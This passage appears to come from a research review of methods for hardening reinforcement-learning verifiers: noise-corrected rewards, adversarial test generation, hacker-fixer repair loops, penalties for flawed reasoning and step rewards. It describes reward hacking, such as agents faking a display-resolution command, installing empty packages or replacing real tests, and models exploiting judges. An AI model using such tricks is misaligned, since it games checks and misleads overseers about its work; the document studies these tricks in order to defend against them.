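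In the main test with artificial errors, the verifier passes 10% of wrong answers (f = 0.1) and fails 20% of right ones (m = 0.2), so J = 1 − f − m = 0.7. A pass then counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. With these values, the corrected reward averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, as it would with a perfect verifier. However, the method needs both error rates and becomes unstable when J is small. At J = 0.1, a pass is worth 10 more than a fail, so one mistaken verdict can change the model a lot.

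The forward correction needs only m. It multiplies each rollout's gradient by a weight:

weight after a pass = m

weight after a fail = m − 1

With m = 0.2, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8, which average 0 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, which leaves more for right ones. The average update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier and is J times as large.

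To estimate m during training, Cai and colleagues send 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small language-model judge. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers, and the judge overturns 8 of the 70 rejections it reviews. At that rate, about 80 of the 700 rejected answers were right, which makes 380 right answers in total, so m is roughly 80/380, or 21%. The estimate assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that the judge is reliable.

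GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel both corrections. With rewards of 0 and 1, each correction only shifts the reward by a constant and sometimes rescales it. GRPO undoes the shift by subtracting the group mean and the rescaling by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore don't divide by the standard deviation, and in the forward version they don't subtract the mean either.

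If errors are random, it is less clear why the corrections help, because the uncorrected reward already moves the model in the right direction on average, as in Rad and colleagues' equation. The forward weight is the ordinary reward minus the constant 1 − m, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update in the idealised case. The benefit must come from practical details such as clipping and small groups. For example, when every rollout in a group fails, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal, while the forward correction gives each rollout a weight of −0.8.

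The corrections did improve results with a real checker. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across six maths benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
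| Checker, with appeals to the judge | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. With eight attempts per problem, it helped two of the models and made the other two slightly worse.

Cai and colleagues also tested verifier errors that depended on the answer's format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6% after uncorrected training, worse than with no training, and 31.9% with the forward correction. This is limited evidence that the correction works against systematic errors, because only the rejection of right answers depended on the format, and models can often learn to avoid that kind of error. The verifier accepted wrong answers at a rate of 20% for every format. The poor result without correction is also surprising, because J was at least 0.35, so the comparison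 may exaggerate the benefit.

Neither correction can remove a systematic false positive, because both use only the verifier's verdict and its average error rates. If the verifier always accepts the incorrect list program, the backward correction gives that program a reward of 1.29 every time, while right answers average 1, so the spurious path still earns more. This is consistent with Zhu and Kang's test on wrong answer keys, in which the forward correction failed. For errors that depend on content, Cai and colleagues recommend repairing the verifier as well.

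### Adding tests that wrong programs fail

In some programming contests, competitors can "hack" a rival's program by finding a valid input on which it fails. Two lists containing 6, 8 and 1 would hack the list program. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had a language model hack programs that passed a weak test suite but failed the contest's official one.

The model reads the program and runs it on small inputs to look for bugs. It might try a graph with two unconnected points, or calculate whether an intermediate value is too large for the computer to store. It then writes code that generates a full-sized test. The test counts as a hack only if it obeys the rules of the problem, a known correct solution handles it, and the target program fails on it. The correct solution also supplies the expected output, so the model can't supply a wrong one.

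Before the system tries to break programs, it looks for invalid inputs that its input checker accepts and valid ones that it rejects, then does the same with outputs. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly hard problems where answers were difficult to check.

On 2,000 contest problems, the new tests rejected about 96% of wrong programs, up from about 85%, while the share of right programs accepted fell by less than a quarter of a percentage point. J therefore rose from about 0.81 to 0.92. Shi and colleagues targeted wrong programs that were known to have passed the earlier tests, so the improvement may be smaller for other wrong programs. When they ran the new tests on programs written by language models, the share that passed fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points.

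Qwen3-4B solved more problems within five attempts when trained with the strengthened tests than when trained with the original ones. This held at every difficulty level on 287 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

That result is more encouraging than Zhang's comparison, in which a larger test suite made little difference to held-out performance. Zhang used smaller models and short tasks, and the models improved little with either suite, so better tests could not have helped much. Contest problems have more demanding edge cases, so missing tests may do more harm there. Neither experiment varied model size and task difficulty separately.

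### Repairing verifiers by repeated attack

Agents that operate a computer can also cheat by tampering with what the verifier inspects. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires a virtual display with three resolutions. Some agents replaced the command that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Others installed empty packages with the right names or started a fake process. Blocking one of these tricks would leave the others available.

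Their repair loop uses three language-model agents:

- The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task.
- The fixer changes the verifier to reject the hacker's trick.
- The solver attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver still passes.

The loop then repeats with the repaired verifier until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which helps a weaker model find weaknesses that a stronger one might find without the code. Tasks that share evaluation software also share repairs. The final verifier for one of KernelBench's graphics-processor tasks consisted entirely of repairs from other tasks.

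Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then tested the results by having the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack them. The attack success rate fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. When they gave the attacker publicly known tricks, the Terminal Bench rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

Repairs can also block legitimate solutions. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a single reference solution. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading code, and the check missed this because the reference solution didn't load code that way.

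Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, added a barrier between the agent and the verifier. The system copies only listed output files into a separate environment and grades them there. It also tests each repair against stored honest solutions. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks after repairs by the weaker GPT-5.6-Luna.

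| Verifier | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks | Successful attacks with access to the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, with checks on honest solutions | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without those checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Repeated repair, with checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

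Repeated repair worked better than a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks, because new attacks can target weaknesses that remain after each change. In one task, the separate environment still received the agent's whole project folder, so the agent could replace the real tests with its own. The loop fixed this by copying only the file the agent was supposed to change. Opus 5 still cheated successfully in 63% of attempts when it could read the final verifier.

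These rates measure how often an agent succeeds when told to cheat. A model in ordinary training has no such instruction but makes many more attempts, so the rates don't predict how often training will reward cheating. Helff and colleagues provide the clearest sign that closing a hole can prevent exploitation during training. Their model stopped gaining from shortcuts when the reward came from the check with renamed objects.

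### Reducing the reward for flawed positives

Ding and colleagues trained a detector to find the first faulty step in flawed positives, which more tests can't catch. They collected solutions with right answers from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and had Qwen3-32B mark the first error in each solution three times. They kept only the solutions for which all three results agreed.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on these examples. A right verdict on whether the solution is flawed earns +1, and a wrong verdict earns −1. If the detector correctly calls a solution flawed, it also loses

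distance from the true first error ÷ number of steps

Suppose the first error in a ten-step solution is in step 3. A detector that picks step 3 earns a reward of 1, and one that picks step 7 earns 0.6. The deduction for picking the wrong step discourages guessing, since a detector that gives only a yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck.

Before training, the small model caught 98% of flawed positives, but only 69% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. After training, it caught 91%, and 87.5% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score was then 89.4%, slightly above the 87.8% of Qwen3-32B, which had supplied the labels.

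The FAPO training method uses the detector to reduce the reward for flawed positives. A right answer with sound reasoning earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and a flawed positive earns 1 − λ. By default, λ = 1, so flawed positives earn 0. These rewards stay fixed, but their effect changes as the model improves. The table gives the advantages for two groups of eight rollouts.

| Rollout | Early group: 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | Later group: 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong |
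|---|---|---|
| Sound, with FAPO | +2.12 | +0.90 |
| Flawed positive, with FAPO | +0.71 | −0.30 |
| Wrong answer, with FAPO | −0.71 | −1.51 |
| Any right answer, with ordinary GRPO | +1.29 | +0.58 |

In the early group, a flawed positive is still better than average, so training reinforces it, though less than a sound solution. In the later group, it is worse than average, and training discourages it. The change comes when

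sound solutions ÷ wrong answers > 2/λ − 1

With λ = 1, this happens once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. Ding and colleagues chose this point because they found that flawed positives help early in training but limit progress later.

The penalty also provides a signal when every answer in a group is right, as on the easy questions where flawed reasoning persisted in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If five of the eight solutions are sound and three are flawed, FAPO gives each sound solution an advantage of +0.77 and each flawed one an advantage of −1.29.

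With Qwen2.5-32B, FAPO raised the average score on six benchmarks from 51.0% to 54.8% and the AIME 2024 score from 38.9% to 42.4%. It increased training time by less than 20%. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on the multiple-choice questions in GPQA-Diamond.

Qwen3-32B both judged these answers and labelled the detector's training data, so the trained model may have partly learned to avoid what Qwen3-32B labels as a flaw. Manual checks of 20 answers per benchmark also found fewer flawed solutions, with counts falling from 4 to 2, from 1 to 0 and from 10 to 7, but the samples are too small to give reliable rates.

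With a 7B model, the score was 32.1 without a penalty, 36.8 with the default penalty and 39.6 with a stronger one. The stronger penalty began to discourage flawed positives once there was one sound solution for every two wrong answers. By Ding and colleagues' formula, that corresponds to λ = 4/3, which gives a flawed positive a reward of −1/3.

### Rewards for individual steps

FAPO still gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so the sound steps in a flawed positive also get its lower reward. Step rewards are meant to fix this by scoring each step separately. The scores must allow for mistakes that the model later corrects, but many step scorers treat everything after the first error as invalid.

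Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a scorer that estimates two probabilities for each step. The break probability is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning. The repair probability is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. The probability that the reasoning is valid after the step is

new validity = old validity × (1 − break) + (1 − old validity) × repair

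Suppose validity is 0.95 before a doubtful step with a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1. The step lowers validity to about 0.20. If the next step appears to correct the mistake, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.7, validity rises to about 0.75.

The scorer learns from human labels on individual steps and from a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. An outcome label applies to the final validity, but it also trains all the earlier probabilities because the final validity depends on them. This reduces the need for human labels but could teach the scorer to overlook flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer despite an uncorrected error. The outcome label on such a solution encourages the scorer to predict that the error was repaired. Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by using solutions that a language-model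 judge has filtered.

The reinforcement learning used the step scores only when every rollout for a problem failed, and ordinary GRPO otherwise. The average across six maths benchmarks was 59.2% before training, 63.0% with GRPO alone and 65.4% with the step scores. The whole gain over GRPO alone came from AIME problems, where the score rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. Scores on the other five benchmarks fell slightly on average.

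Four other step scorers did worse than GRPO alone. One of them, trained only on human step labels, produced an average of 59.0%, below the untrained model. Gan and colleagues' scorer lost most of its benefit when it could not predict repairs, and the average fell to 63.2%.

Step scores applied only when all answers were wrong, so flawed positives, which reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, still earned the full reward. The experiment therefore supports using step rewards to learn from failed attempts, but gives little evidence that they prevent the reinforcement of flawed positives.

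### When the model learns to exploit the judge

A more detailed reward gives a model more ways to score well without reasoning well. Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the proportion of correct steps before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was very confident about, which left large jumps in its reasoning. Its performance improved early in training and then stalled.

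Accuracy on a fixed set of answers may not reveal such weaknesses. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that model-based verifiers can be more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed data but easier to exploit in training. A pattern that the verifier wrongly accepts hardly affects measured accuracy if it is rare in the fixed set, but training can make it common, as happened with the empty answers and "Thought Process:" outputs described earlier.

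Cai and colleagues' judge had a simpler problem. It was already unreliable before training. It wrongly accepted 168 of 500 answers to MATH-500 problems and wrongly rejected 81, while the rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 right ones. In one case, the judge accepted a solution in which the model had miscopied a sum and left its answer box empty. The judge's errors help explain why training on its verdicts did worse than training on the checker's for all four models.

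The harm a judge's mistakes can do also depends on how training uses the judge. In FAPO, the detector can only reduce the reward of an answer that matches the key. If it misses flawed reasoning, the model gets the ordinary reward for a right answer, but a wrong answer is never counted as correct. With appeals, a judge's mistake can cause a wrong answer to be rewarded. Without the forward correction, appeals lowered first-attempt accuracy for three of Cai and colleagues' four models.

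In FAPO, the trained detector led to better results than the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so better detection on fixed data carried over to training. Huang and colleagues' finding is still a reason to keep auditing rewarded rollouts during training, with a method that doesn't contribute to the reward.

### Reversing lock-in

Repairing the verifier may not be enough once a spurious path dominates. Suppose such a path makes up 99.9% of rollouts on a problem and a sound path makes up the rest. With an accurate verifier and groups of eight rollouts, only 0.8% of groups contain a sound solution, and the other groups provide no learning signal for GRPO. In the single-parameter model at a learning rate of 1, it takes roughly 400 groups to bring the sound path back to 50% of rollouts, or roughly 4,000 if its share starts at 0.01%.

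A language model may recover faster than this if other problems reward the same sound method, or more slowly because real learning rates are much smaller. A KL penalty during the faulty training would help by keeping more probability on the alternatives.

Egashira and colleagues' experiments, which falsely rewarded the word "python", suggest that a decline in accuracy can reverse while the model still produces some right answers. Qwen's accuracy began to recover when the word earned the false reward only some of the time, and frequent use of an accurate verifier prevented a collapse.

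Switching to an accurate reward may also change behaviour without removing what the model has learned. Zhang describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which one branch of training used the true reward. The rate of reward hacking fell to 3%, but the model kept the ability to hack. A low rate of hacking after the switch is therefore weak evidence that the model would behave well if the faulty reward returned.

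If a sound path has become too rare to sample, training needs another source of information, such as worked solutions to imitate. Step rewards could also help, because they distinguish between rollouts when all the final answers are wrong. However, Gan and colleagues started from an ordinary model, so their results don't show whether step rewards can correct a model that has already settled on spurious reasoning. Returning to a checkpoint from before that reasoning became dominant avoids the problem but loses the training done since then.

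Undoing lock-in is easier when the weight is a stored score. An engineer can repair the verifier, then either reset the score or delete the item. Deletion is safer if agents can read the item directly, because Vaid's agents often copied cheats even when the record marked them as rejected. The engineer also has to check memories that agents wrote after reading the bad item, because these may contain the same mistake.

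### Remedies by cause

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate and continued exploration | Unlucky early trials | Slower learning | Proofs for simple systems, and simulations |
| Randomised search, more even weights, action dropout | A spurious path's early lead | More attempts on unlikely paths | Wider search helped in most tests; even weights had mixed results |
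| Corrected updates | Random verifier errors | Estimating the error rates | Gains of 1.4 to 2.4 points in maths; no remedy for repeated false positives |
| Stronger tests and repair loops | Holes in the verifier | Many model calls, and some risk to honest solutions | Far fewer wrong results accepted; mixed effects on trained models |
| Penalty for flawed positives | Right answers from unsound reasoning | A trained detector and up to 20% more training time | Average gain of 3.8 points; little change in flawed reasoning on multiple-choice questions |
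| Step rewards | Shared credit within a solution | Step labels, and a scorer that the model may exploit | Average gain of 2.4 points with the best scorer; several others did worse than GRPO |
| Runs with and without a memory | Shared credit among memories | Extra runs | Better forecasts and better choice of memories |
| Regular use of an accurate verifier | Repeated errors and approaching lock-in | Expensive checks | Prevented one collapse when used every second step |
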